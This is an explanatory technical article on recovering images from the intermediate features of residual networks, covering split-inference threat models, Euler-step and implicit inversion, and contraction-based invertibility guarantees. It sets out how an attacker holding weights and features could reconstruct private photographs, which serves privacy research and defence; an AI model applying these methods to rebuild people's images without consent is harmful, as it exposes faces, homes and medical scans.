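# Reconstructing Inputs from the Intermediate Features of Invertible Residual Networks

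## Residual networks, their features and who can see them

Input recovery means reconstructing a neural network's input from its features, the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. A single photograph usually produces thousands of features, and a person cannot see the picture by looking at them, which is partly why engineers have come to treat features as safer to send or store than the photograph itself. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) traces some of the earliest work on input recovery to interpretability, where researchers wanted to find out how much of an image survives inside a network, not to mount an attack.

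A residual network is a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input, whereas an older design would replace the input altogether. The computation resembles a series of small steps, which raises the question of whether someone who knows the steps can retrace them.

### What a classifier computes

A digital photograph is a list of numbers. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph has an intensity from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue at every pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. An image classifier is a function that turns this list into a much shorter list of scores, one per category. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 categories. A final operation, the softmax, rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which users read as the network's confidence in each category.

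The network's layers turn pixels into scores. An ordinary layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, most often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In image networks, the weights are mostly arranged in small filters that slide across the picture. Each filter produces one grid of numbers, called a channel, so a layer outputs a stack of grids. Training adjusts the weights on a set of labelled examples, after which they stay fixed while the features change with every picture.

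He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced residual networks in several sizes. The 18-layer version produces these features from one photograph:

| Point in the network | Height × width × channels | Count of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Input photograph | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 × 64 | 802,816 |
| First group of residual blocks | 56 × 56 × 64 | 200,704 |
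| Second group | 28 × 28 × 128 | 100,352 |
| Third group | 14 × 14 × 256 | 50,176 |
| Fourth group | 7 × 7 × 512 | 25,088 |
| Average pooling | 1 × 1 × 512 | 512 |

The early layers hold more numbers than the photograph, and the last group of blocks holds exactly a sixth as many as the photograph. This smaller set of features might still determine the image, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and so a photograph carries far less information than 150,528 independent numbers would. Average pooling discards more information, because it replaces each 7-by-7 grid with its mean, and infinitely many grids have the same mean.

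### The residual block

Write x for the input to a group of layers. An ordinary group computes some function of x and passes on only the result. A residual block outputs

y = x + g(x),

where g is the function that the block's own layers compute, typically two or three convolutions with ReLUs in between. The path that carries x unchanged around those layers is the skip connection. The contrast is plainest when every weight is zero: the ordinary group then outputs zero whatever the picture, while the residual block outputs x.

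He and colleagues introduced this design because very deep networks were training worse than shallower ones. Their 34-layer network without skip connections misclassified 28.54% of ImageNet's validation images, against 27.94% for an 18-layer one. It also did worse on the training images, which rules out overfitting as the cause. In principle the extra layers could have copied their input, but training did not find that solution. Skip connections make copying the easy default, and with them the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%. He and colleagues also found that the learned corrections are generally small, which gives some support to the picture of small steps.

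Their block departs from x + g(x) in two places. First, it applies a ReLU after the addition, which sets any negative entry in the sum to zero. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) examined blocks without that final ReLU, in which a signal can travel directly from any block to any other. Second, the skip connection cannot carry x unchanged where the grids shrink, which happens three times in the 18-layer network. It either keeps every second row and column and pads the extra channels with zeros, or applies a learned linear map.

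Even in the clean form, a skip connection passes on x only as part of a sum, y = x + g(x). Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *PEEL the Layers and Find Yourself*, describe a block's output as a noisy version of its input, which is a good intuition but does not by itself give a way to remove the noise. Someone who has y and knows g wants x = y − g(x), but computing g(x) requires the unknown x.

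How much this matters depends on how sharply g changes with x. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For example, g(x) = 0.5x halves the distance between any two numbers, so its constant is 0.5. The inputs 2 and 6 are 4 apart, and their outputs 1 and 3 are 2 apart. For 3x the constant is 3. With the ReLU, the factor varies between pairs. It leaves 2 and 6 unchanged, a factor of 1, and sends −6 and −2 both to zero, a factor of 0. Its constant is 1, the largest factor for any pair. A function whose constant is below 1 is a contraction. If g is a contraction, an error in a guess at x produces a smaller error in the guessed correction, which an attacker can exploit.

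### Scoring a reconstruction

Most studies compare a reconstruction with the original pixel by pixel. The mean squared error, or MSE, is the average of the squared differences over all pixel values. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, expresses the same error on a decibel scale where higher is better. For 8-bit images, whose values run from 0 to 255,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE).

If every value in a reconstruction is off by 10, the MSE is 100, the ratio 65,025 / 100 is 650.25, its logarithm is 2.813, and the PSNR is 28.1 decibels. Halving the error to 5 lowers the MSE to 25 and adds about 6 decibels. A uniform mid-grey rectangle differs from any image by at most 127.5 per value, so its MSE is at most 16,256 and its PSNR is at least 6.0 decibels. A reconstruction that scores below 6.0 decibels is therefore worse than a plain grey rectangle.

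Some authors rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1, which turns an MSE of 100 into 0.0015 but leaves the PSNR unchanged. Also, applying the PSNR formula to a mean MSE does not give the mean PSNR. For one set of faces, Arif and colleagues report a mean MSE of 774.17 and a mean PSNR of 20.12, but the formula gives 19.2 for that mean MSE.

Pixel error also favours blurry reconstructions. As Perera and colleagues explain, a model trained to minimise squared error returns roughly the average of all the images that share the given features, and an average of many faces can score better than a sharp face with slightly misplaced edges. For some purposes another measure makes more sense, such as how many words of a scanned page text-recognition software can read in the reconstruction.

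### Where features leave their owner

Split inference runs the first layers of a network on a user's device and sends the resulting features to a server, which runs the rest. Perera and colleagues give the example of a camera that sends features to a server for object detection. The method suits cameras, phones and drones, which have limited computing power, and the image itself never leaves the device. The obvious attacker is the server's operator. In *Position Matters*, Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026) assume an "honest-but-curious" cloud, whose operator completes the computation correctly but also tries to rebuild the image from the features. An eavesdropper on the connection would have the same features. *TrustCLIP* (2026), a paper on a widely used model that links images with text, lists faces, home interiors and medical images among the things that intercepted features could expose.

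Split learning divides the training of a network in a similar way. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Split learning for health* for hospitals that cannot share patient data. A radiology centre computes the layers up to a chosen point, the cut layer, and sends the output to a server. The server finishes the pass, works out how the weights should change, and returns only the gradients (the directions of adjustment) at the cut layer. The scans stay at the centre, but this exchange repeats throughout training, so the server's operator keeps collecting features. *LightSplit* (2026) points out that these are features of each individual sample, whereas some other forms of collaborative training reveal only aggregated updates. The operator can also interfere with training. In *Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe an attack in which the server returns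 forged gradients to steer the client's layers towards features that the attacker can already decode, although this makes detection more likely.

Features also leak from storage. Search and face-matching systems keep embeddings, the feature vectors that a network outputs for each item, often in databases run by outside firms. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, consider an attacker who runs or breaches such a database. They recovered 47% of the words in document pages from stored vectors that a public model had produced. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, also include database administrators, cloud-provider staff and anyone who finds a misconfigured folder or an old backup among the possible attackers. Deleting a record may not remove its vector. The database ChromaDB marks the record as deleted but leaves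 the vector on disk. Chakraborttii and colleagues deleted 500 records through the normal interface and then extracted all 500 vectors. In a test on face embeddings, they identified the right person 99% of the time by matching vectors against labelled ones. The test shows that stored vectors can reveal identity, but not that the images can be reconstructed.

In a subtler case, a company receives the image legitimately and promises not to keep it. Arif and colleagues observe that such a provider may still cache the output of the last residual block, because engineers use it to recalibrate the classifier's reported confidence. The provider could then rebuild the image later without having stored it. It is unusually well placed to do this because it owns the network and has all of its weights.

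### What the attacker holds

These settings differ in how much of the computation the attacker sees. A split-inference server ordinarily receives the output of one layer. More may be visible when several small devices share a network. *Predictive Rolling-Horizon Optimization for Commitment-Aware Model-Parallel Inference under Spatio-Temporal Edge Dynamics* (2026) tests an attacker who combines features from several consecutive layers of an 18-layer residual network running on Raspberry Pi computers. Someone who steals features may also get only some of them. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026), half the values of a face embedding were enough to rebuild the general structure of the face. Depth also matters because deeper features tend to be more abstract, but Zhou and colleagues warn that depth does not give reliable protection, since its effect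 varies with the architecture and the task.

Knowledge of the network matters at least as much. An attacker who knows the weights has white-box access and can compute g for any input. An attacker without them has black-box access, but may still be able to run the network on pictures they choose and record the features. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reserves "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and would class someone with the weights but not the training data as a gray-box attacker. Zhou and colleagues require only the architecture and the weights. Their definition is more useful for reconstruction, because undoing a block requires its weights but no training data.

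The number of observations also matters. Features from many different inputs help an attacker model the part of the network they cannot see. The attack in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) improves as training continues and more features reach the server. If the network adds fresh random noise on each run, an attacker can average much of it away, but only by seeing the same input pass through many times. A camera frame normally passes through once. In split learning, a scan passes through on every round of training, though the weights change between rounds.

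The image being reconstructed may or may not come from the network's training set. Extracting training data from a trained model is a separate problem.

Tao, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning with Data Privacy via Residual Perturbation*, test the case most favourable to an attacker. They passed an image from the Internet through 100 small residual steps with a known function, then reversed the steps from the complete, noise-free result. This recovered the image almost perfectly. An ordinary classifier is harder to invert because it shrinks its feature grids, uses pooling, and applies corrections that were not designed to be reversible. An attacker with access to a server or database may also lack the weights or some of the features. Whether the input can be recovered therefore depends on both the network and what the attacker can access.

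## Running a residual network backwards as Euler steps and as a differential equation

An attacker who has the weights and a full set of features must still undo the blocks one at a time, without knowing the input that produced each correction. One argument that this is possible is that a residual network resembles a numerical method for solving a differential equation forward in time, and many differential equations can also be solved backwards.

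### A residual block as an Euler step

A differential equation dx/dt = F(x, t) specifies how fast a quantity x changes at each time t. Its solution is the path x(t) that starts at a given x(0) and changes at the specified rate throughout. Most such equations have no solution that anyone can write as a formula, so mathematicians follow the path in small steps. Euler's method, the simplest way of doing so, treats the rate as constant for a short time h:

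x(t + h) ≈ x(t) + h · F(x(t), t).

The right-hand side becomes a residual block when g(x) replaces h · F(x, t). The features correspond to the moving quantity, and depth corresponds to time. The weights differ from block to block, just as the rate F changes with t. A network of L blocks then covers the interval from t = 0 to t = 1 in steps of h = 1/L.

The exact solution of dx/dt = x with x(0) = 1 reaches 2.718 at t = 1. One Euler step gives 2, ten steps give 2.594 and a hundred give 2.705, so the error shrinks roughly in proportion to the step size. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) applies the same reasoning to networks. As the number of layers grows and the step shrinks, the residual update formally becomes a neural differential equation, whose rate F is a neural network.

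This example refines one fixed equation, but a deeper residual network is trained afresh, and its weights may be entirely different from a shallower network's. The step size is also partly a convention. *ANODE* (Gholami, Keutzer and Biros, 2019) treats each block as a separate equation, solved with a single Euler step of length 1. We can equally describe L blocks as steps of length 1/L along an equation whose rate is L times larger. Each block computes the same update either way, so writing a network as an Euler scheme does not make its steps small.

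### Why solutions cannot cross

If F has a finite Lipschitz constant in x, then by the Picard–Lindelöf theorem exactly one solution passes through any given point at any given time. Paths that start from different inputs can therefore never be at the same point at the same time, so they reach different end states. Following the equation with the sign of F reversed leads from an end state back to the only input that could have produced it.

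When x is a single number, paths that cannot meet must keep their order, though with two or more numbers they can go round each other. A residual network can reverse the order even for a single number, because it jumps from one block's output to the next. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, trained 300-layer networks on two functions of one number, x²/2 and −x²/2. For positive inputs, the second function reverses the order. The paths for x²/2 were smooth and stayed apart, while those for −x²/2 were irregular and intersected.

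Paths can cross without losing information, which disappears only when they merge. For example, the block x − 2x = −x swaps 1 and −1, which no differential equation in one variable can do, and applying the block again restores them. *Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2019) reports both crossing and merging in an ordinary residual network. The network was trained to turn numbers between −2 and 2 into their noisy cubes at half depth and back into noisy copies of themselves at the end.

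Gholami and colleagues describe a block that outputs z − 3 · max(0, z), which maps both −2 and 1 to −2. The corresponding differential equation, dz/dt = −3 · max(0, z), is reversible and keeps these inputs apart. It leaves −2 unchanged and shrinks 1 smoothly to about 0.05 by t = 1. The block's single large Euler step is not reversible because it carries 1 past zero to −2.

Even for the equation there is a proviso, which is that the solution must exist over the whole interval. Gholami and colleagues give the example dz/dt = z³. Starting from z₀, its solution is

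z(t) = z₀ / √(1 − 2z₀²t),

and this formula holds only while t < 1/(2z₀²). An input of 0.5 reaches 0.707 at t = 1. An input of 1 goes to infinity at t = 0.5, so it has no end state at t = 1 from which anyone could start back. The same happens to every input of size 0.707 or more. A residual block that computes z + z³ would turn 1 into 2 without any difficulty, and nothing in its output would show that the equation had broken down.

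z³ causes trouble because its slope grows without limit. Convolutions and ReLUs with fixed weights have a bounded slope, so an equation built from them has a solution over any finite interval and is mathematically reversible. The reversal can still be hard to compute accurately, because some reversed equations amplify small numerical errors enormously.

### The argument from reversibility to leakage

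Tao and colleagues use this picture to argue that residual networks leak private data. Their paper, which appeared in a leading IEEE journal in 2026, proposes adding random noise to every residual block, and the differential equation supplies the motivation. Its reasoning has five steps:

1. A residual network approximates a differential equation.
2. That equation is reversible.
3. So an attacker can recover an input from its features.
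4. So the network exposes its training data.
5. Random noise in the blocks removes the reversibility and protects the data.

The paper's wording is more cautious than this outline. It calls the continuous limit "heuristic" and says only that the network "might be exposed to data privacy leakage". The claims about training data and noise need separate evidence. The equation is reversible whenever F is Lipschitz, but it remains doubtful whether a trained network stays close enough to such an equation to inherit its reversibility.

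### One image and a hand-written rule

The paper's evidence for recovery is a single picture from the Internet, which was recovered almost perfectly. Tao and colleagues took the picture from t = 0 to t = 1 in 100 Euler steps of 0.01, then worked back by subtracting a correction at each step. They judged the recovery by eye and reported no pixel error or PSNR.

The rate F, which the paper calls a velocity field, is a short hand-written program with no weights, not a trained network. For each pixel position, it returns the value of another pixel in the same colour channel of the current image. Sines and cosines with an amplitude of 50 pixels set how far away the other pixel lies, and positions past one edge wrap around to the opposite edge. Each forward step therefore adds to the image one hundredth of a scrambled copy of itself. By t = 1, the features are approximately the original plus one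 scrambled copy, half of a twice-scrambled copy, and smaller amounts of copies scrambled more times.

If P is the copying rule, so that F(x) = Px, then a forward step multiplies the image by 1 + 0.01P and a reverse step multiplies it by 1 − 0.01P. Together they multiply it by 1 − 0.0001P², which subtracts a ten-thousandth of a twice-scrambled copy of the image. Because the rule is the same at every step, the order of multiplication does not matter, and 100 steps in each direction leave an error of at most about 1% of the brightest pixel value. On a scale of 0 to 255 that is 2.6 levels, which gives a PSNR of about 40 decibels or better. This is an easy case, since any photograph would be recovered this well, rounding aside.

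The bound is so small because the rule is linear, does not change with depth, and never enlarges the greatest pixel difference between two images. With a step of 0.01, the corrections to two images therefore differ at any pixel by at most 0.01 times that greatest difference. Nothing in ordinary training keeps this factor near 0.01, and the weights usually change from block to block. The demonstration confirms that tiny Euler steps are nearly reversible, but the program's writers chose to make the steps tiny.

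### Two meanings of "backward Euler"

Tao and colleagues call their reversal a backward Euler iteration. Behrmann and colleagues use the same name for a different calculation. Write the forward step as y = x + g(x). The two calculations are:

- the explicit reverse step, x ≈ y − g(y), in the paper by Tao and colleagues;
- the implicit equation, x = y − g(x), in the paper by Behrmann and colleagues.

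The explicit reverse step evaluates the correction at the output y, which the attacker has. It takes one pass through the block but is only approximate, because the network computed the correction at the input x. The implicit equation is the forward step rearranged, so the true input satisfies it exactly, but x appears on both sides and the attacker has to solve for it.

For g(x) = 0.5x and an input of 4, the residual block outputs y = 6. The explicit reverse step gives 6 − 3 = 3. The implicit equation is x = 6 − 0.5x, whose only solution is 4. Textbooks on numerical methods use "backward Euler" for implicit schemes, so Behrmann and colleagues use the term in its standard sense. If g is a contraction, repeating x ← y − g(x) from a first guess of x = y solves the implicit equation. The explicit reverse step is the first iteration.

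To step back from time t + Δt to time t, the formula of Tao and colleagues evaluates F with the weights belonging to t + Δt, although the forward step used those belonging to t. In a real network, this would mean subtracting the next block's correction instead of that of the block being undone. Their demonstration is unaffected because the copying rule is the same at all times. Sander and colleagues use the same explicit approach but with the weights of the block they are undoing, which is the version an attacker would want.

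### How large the error becomes

The equation dx/dt = ax, run from 0 to 1, shows how the error of the explicit reverse step depends on the rate and the number of steps. With N steps of size h = 1/N, each forward step multiplies x by 1 + a/N, and each reverse step multiplies it by 1 − a/N. After N steps each way, the fraction of the input that returns is

(1 − a²/N²)ᴺ.

| Rate a | Steps | Features from an input of 1 | Value after explicit reversal |
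|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.705 | 0.990 |
| 5 | 100 | 131.5 | 0.779 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With many steps the loss is roughly a²/N, so doubling the rate a requires four times as many steps for the same accuracy. With a single step the loss is exactly a². At a = 1, the network turns an input of 1 into 2, and the explicit reverse step subtracts 2 from 2 and returns 0. This failure comes from the reverse method, since dividing by 2 would recover the input. At a = −1, the network's single forward step turns every input into 0, so no method can recover the original input. The equation dx/dt = −x shrinks its input only to 0.37 of its size by t = 1, so it remains reversible.

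A linear correction g can act on each pattern in an image at a different rate. If reversal returned every pattern at 0.779 of its strength, the picture would only be darker, which a viewer could correct, but returning some patterns almost whole and others at 0.779 or zero would distort it. ReLUs also make the error uneven, because it depends on the sign of the input. For the block z + a · max(0, z), Gholami and colleagues show that explicit reversal of a positive input z₀ leaves an error of a²z₀, at least while the output is positive. A negative input passes through unchanged and is recovered exactly.

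Sander and colleagues prove a bound for nonlinear corrections. They consider blocks of the form x + f(x)/N, where N is the number of blocks and f has its own weights in each. If f never exceeds a size C and its Lipschitz constant never exceeds K, the distance between the true input and the recovered one is at most

(e^K − 1) · C / N,

plus terms that shrink as 1/N². For K = 1 and N = 100, the main term is 1.7% of C. For K = 5 and N = 23, it is more than six times C, which guarantees nothing. A bound is a worst case, and a particular picture may come back much better. Still, the exponential shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as the corrections become more sensitive to their input.

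### Unit steps and unrelated weights

The usual objection to this is that a trained residual network has no factor of 1/N, so its steps have size one, and the weights of one block need not resemble those of the next. The longest run of blocks at one resolution in the 101-layer network is 23, far fewer than the hundred tiny steps of the image demonstration.

Sander and colleagues show that a network can give a different result from its differential equation, even with the 1/N factor, if the weights of successive blocks are unrelated. In one of their examples, the weight alternates between +1 and −1 from block to block, and each block adds 1/N times the square of its weight. Every block therefore adds 1/N, and the network turns 0 into 1 at any depth. The differential equation also needs weights between the blocks. If these are filled in by linear interpolation, the weight passes through zero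 on its way from +1 to −1, and its square averages only 1/3. The equation therefore turns 0 into 1/3, and the gap of 2/3 remains however many blocks there are.

This network is still trivial to reverse because its corrections do not depend on x, so the explicit reverse step subtracts exactly what each block added. The bound on the reversal error likewise depends only on the size and sensitivity of each correction, not on how much the weights vary with depth. An attacker can therefore recover an input even if the network does not approximate a differential equation, provided the steps are small enough to undo. This means the first premise of the leakage argument is stronger than the third requires.

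Experiments on trained weights cast doubt on both closeness and small steps. Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, trained networks of increasing depth and measured how the weights changed. They found three patterns, and none matched the assumptions behind the usual neural differential equation:

- In fully connected networks with the smooth activation function tanh, the weights did vary smoothly with depth after rescaling. The theory for that pattern leads to a linear equation, in which the nonlinearity of the layers has vanished.
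- In fully connected networks with ReLUs, the weights jumped irregularly from layer to layer. When Cohen and colleagues kept only the smooth trend in the weights and discarded the jumps, the loss rose about tenfold, so the irregular part was doing real work.
- In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the largest weights barely shrank as the number of blocks rose from 8 to 121. Cohen and colleagues concluded that neither an ordinary nor a stochastic differential equation describes the limit.

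The convolutional networks most resemble the image classifiers an attacker would meet, although they lacked batch normalisation, a rescaling layer that most residual classifiers include. If a few blocks keep large weights however deep the network is, adding more blocks does not make their steps small, and the 1/N guarantee does not apply to them. This is an inference from the size of the weights; Cohen and colleagues did not try to run the networks backwards.

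The follow-up *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022) treats irregular weights like those of the ReLU networks as the increments of a random-looking path. The individual weights have no smooth limit, but their running sum converges to a continuous, jagged curve. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) finds a similar division at the start of training. Independent random weights with corrections scaled by 1/√L lead to a stochastic differential equation, with continual random disturbances, while weights that vary smoothly with depth and corrections scaled by 1/L lead to an ordinary differential equation.

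The choice between those scalings affects how accurately the network can be reversed. Suppose each of a network's L blocks multiplies a single number by either 1 + 1/√L or 1 − 1/√L, with the sign chosen at random. Whatever the sign, the explicit reverse step recovers the block's input multiplied by 1 − 1/L. Reversing all L blocks therefore returns only about 0.37 of the original input, whether L is a hundred or a thousand. With 1/L in place of 1/√L, the returned fraction approaches 1 as the network deepens.

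More recent theory partly answers the complaint about unrelated weights. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, studies networks with L blocks of M units each, where the weights start out random and independent in every block and the corrections are scaled by 1/(LM). Because each correction is small, the features hardly move over a stretch of many blocks, and the random corrections in that stretch average out. The network then follows what Chizat calls a mean ODE, whose rate is the average over the random weights. The gap between the network and this ODE is of order 1/L + 1/√(LM) and stays that small for a fixed number of training steps, so even one unit per block suffices if the network is deep enough.

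*Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, 2026) extends this result to networks whose feature vectors also grow large, as long as the vectors' length stays well below depth times width. So independent weights are compatible with a differential equation, but only under the 1/depth scaling. The theory does not cover classifiers of ordinary depth with unit steps, or the scalings that lead to stochastic equations. It does describe some models that people might use, since Chizat cites experiments in which language models scaled this way performed as well as any.

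Sander and colleagues tested the explicit reverse step in real image networks as a way to save memory during training. Training normally stores the features of every layer, which takes about 22 gigabytes for a 152-layer network and a batch of 128 images, compared with 220 megabytes for the weights. Recomputing the features backwards from the output would save nearly all of that memory. The method failed when they trained a 101-layer network on ImageNet, although they applied it only to the group of 23 blocks.

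Training with recomputed features succeeded in a much deeper network with smaller steps. A network whose blocks shared weights within each group was trained first. Its weights were then copied into a network with 100 blocks per group, where they were allowed to differ between blocks as training continued with recomputed features. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 73.1% to 75.1%. On CIFAR-10, explicit reversal gave large test errors in shallow networks but matched ordinary training in deep ones, which is consistent with the 1/N bound.

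Adding the factor 1/N to a 101-layer network barely changed its ImageNet accuracy, which was 77.9% with the factor and 77.8% without it. This does not show that the steps had become small, because training can enlarge the weights to compensate.

Errors that make recovered features too inaccurate for useful gradients might still leave a face recognisable, and Sander and colleagues did not compare reconstructed photographs with the originals. The failure on the 101-layer network is therefore good evidence that the explicit reverse step is inaccurate at ordinary depths, but only weak evidence that an attacker would see nothing recognisable. An attacker with the weights could also try to solve the implicit equation x = y − g(x) for each block instead of doing a single subtraction. Whether that equation has a single solution depends on g, not on how closely the network follows a differential equation.

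## When a residual block has exactly one inverse

The implicit equation x = y − g(x) can have one solution, several or none, depending on the correction g. Even if it has only one, an attacker can fail to find it by using a method that does not converge.

### Injective, invertible and solvable

A function is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. It is invertible if it is injective and every possible output comes from some input. The function that turns a number x into the pair (x, 0) is injective but not invertible, since no input produces (3, 1). Injectivity is enough for an attacker, because the features they hold came from an input.

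Neither property gives a method for finding the input. A block can be invertible even if fixed-point inversion, which repeats x ← y − g(x), fails on it. For example, a block with g(x) = 2x outputs 3x, so dividing by 3 inverts it. For an output of 3, the true input is 1, but fixed-point inversion gives 3, −3, 9 and −15, doubling the distance from 1 at each step. Moving only halfway to each new value gives 3, 0, 1.5, 0.75 and 1.125, and this sequence converges to 1.

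For language models, too, proving that an inverse exists does not provide a way to compute it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, for essentially all weights, a standard language model gives different prompts different final representations. Recovering the prompt required a separate algorithm, SIPIT.

A ReLU layer without a skip connection often loses information. *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer* (2026) concerns such layers with n inputs, m outputs and random weights. Without the ReLU, the layer is injective when m is at least n. With the ReLU, injectivity requires every input to produce at least n positive outputs. Reversing an input's sign swaps which outputs are positive and which are zero, so either the input or its negative makes at most half of them positive. The layer therefore needs at least 2n outputs. A residual block can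 be injective with only n because the skip connection adds the input x to the result.

### Counting features before and after pooling

Some layers cannot be inverted exactly, whatever their weights, because they output fewer numbers than they take in. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Behrmann and colleagues' invertible residual network for these images first adds 13 channels of zeros, which makes 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 numbers. An ordinary residual network would then shrink its grids by skipping rows and columns. This network instead rearranges each 2-by-2 patch of a channel into four channels at a single position, which shrinks the grids but keeps the count the same. After two such rearrangements, the features form an 8 × 8 × 256 stack, which is still 16,384 numbers.

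The extra channels were added for accuracy, which fell by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 without them. They would also let an attacker check a reconstruction without seeing the original image, because these 13 channels are zeros in a correct reconstruction.

To classify the image, the network rescales the 16,384 features, applies a nonlinearity and replaces each 8-by-8 grid with its average, which leaves 256 numbers. An image with 8 bits per value takes 24,576 bits, while 256 features at the usual 32 bits take 8,192. There are far more possible images than possible sets of pooled features, so nearly every image shares its pooled features with others. Before pooling, the features take up 524,288 bits, which is enough to give every image different features, but this alone does not make the network injective.

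The 18-layer ImageNet network has no perfect inverse even before pooling, because its last group of blocks outputs 25,088 features, or 802,816 bits, while a 224 by 224 photograph takes 1,204,224 bits. A set of features may still fit only one natural-looking picture, but to find it an attacker needs assumptions about what pictures look like as well as the network's equations.

### The contraction theorem

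The main guarantee applies to blocks that keep the number of features the same. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of g. If L is below 1, then every output y comes from exactly one input, and fixed-point inversion finds it from any starting point. Behrmann and colleagues derive this from the Banach fixed-point theorem. Let ‖x‖ be the length of a list of numbers x, and let T(x) = y − g(x) be one update. Since y is fixed, T(x) and T(x′) are exactly as far apart as g(x) and g(x′) for any two inputs x and x′.

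- **There is at most one solution.** If x and x′ both solve the equation, then x − x′ = g(x′) − g(x), so ‖x − x′‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖. With L below 1, this is possible only if the distance is zero.
- **There is at least one solution.** Start from any x₀ and apply T repeatedly. Each step is at most L times as long as the one before, so all the steps after the nth add up to at most Lⁿ(1 + L + L² + …) times the length of the first. That total shrinks to zero as n grows. The sequence therefore settles on a limit, and T leaves the limit unchanged.

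The same two-part argument appears in *Quantum Orthogonal Separable Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025), a paper on networks for solving physics equations. To recover the input to a network of such blocks, the attacker inverts them from last to first.

The second part of the proof also gives an error bound. After n updates,

‖x − xₙ‖ ≤ Lⁿ / (1 − L) · ‖x₁ − x₀‖.

The attacker can calculate the right-hand side without knowing x, provided they have an upper limit for L. Behrmann and colleagues start from x₀ = y, which is close to x when the correction is small. For the block x + 0.5x with an output of 1.5, the true input is 1 and L is 0.5:

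| Updates | Estimate of the input | Actual error | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |

The explicit reverse step makes only the first update, 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, which leaves an error of 25%. Each further update takes one more pass through the block and halves the error.

Convergence slows sharply as L approaches 1, and the inverse becomes more sensitive to errors in the features. The block's outputs for two inputs x and x′ differ by at least ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖, which is at least (1 − L)‖x − x′‖. An error in the output therefore grows by a factor of at most 1/(1 − L) when the attacker runs the block backwards.

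| L | Updates that guarantee an error below 1% of the first step | Largest growth of an error in the features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 17 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 66 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 917 | 100 |

These growth factors multiply from block to block, so a deep network can be invertible in theory but hard to invert from rounded features. For a single block, an attacker can use the same factor to bound the error in a candidate input. They run the candidate through the block, measure how far the result is from y, and multiply that distance by 1/(1 − L).

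The theorem covers some networks for which the bound of Sander and colleagues on the explicit reverse step gives no guarantee. One example is a network of 23 blocks of the form x + f(x)/23, where f has a Lipschitz constant of 5. The correction f(x)/23 has a Lipschitz constant of 5/23, or about 0.22, so every block has exactly one inverse and each update reduces the error by a factor of at least 4.6.

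### Blocks outside the theorem

Behrmann and colleagues point out that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The block x + a · max(0, x), which Gholami and colleagues use as a miniature ReLU block, shows both how invertibility can fail and which invertible blocks the condition excludes. The Lipschitz constant of its correction is |a|, so the theorem covers values of a between −1 and 1.

- If a is 1 or more, the theorem does not apply, but the block is invertible. It multiplies positive inputs by 1 + a and leaves negative ones alone, so no two inputs meet.
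- If a is −1, every positive input becomes 0, and nobody can tell them apart.
- If a is below −1, positive inputs land on negative outputs that negative inputs also produce.

With a = −3, for example, the inputs −2 and 1 both give an output of −2. Every negative output of this block comes from two inputs, and no input gives a positive output.

Fixed-point inversion does not detect this. If it starts from the output −2, the first update returns −2 and the method appears to have converged, even if the true input was 1. Starting at 0.9, close to the other solution, it gives 0.7, 0.1, −1.7 and then −2, because the updates move away from 1 unless they start there exactly. Running −2 forward as a check also gives the right output, so an attacker could discover the mistake only from other knowledge about the input.

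A stack of blocks can violate the condition even when each block satisfies it. Two blocks that each compute x + 0.9x together multiply the input by 3.61, as a single block with g(x) = 2.61x would. In general, according to *LiD-GLM* (2026), a stack of contractive blocks equals the identity plus a correction whose Lipschitz constant is finite but may exceed 1. The attacker should therefore invert the stack one block at a time, which requires the weights of every block.

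Contractive blocks also cannot represent some invertible functions. When x is a single number and g is a contraction, x + g(x) always increases with x, and so does the output of any stack of these blocks. Such a stack therefore cannot compute −x, even though −x is its own inverse.

### Spectral normalisation and its cost

Ordinary training doesn't ensure that L stays below 1, so Behrmann and colleagues enforce it. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector, which is called the spectral norm or largest singular value of W. Nonlinearities such as ReLU have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their individual constants, so keeping every linear layer's spectral norm below 1 makes the whole correction a contraction.

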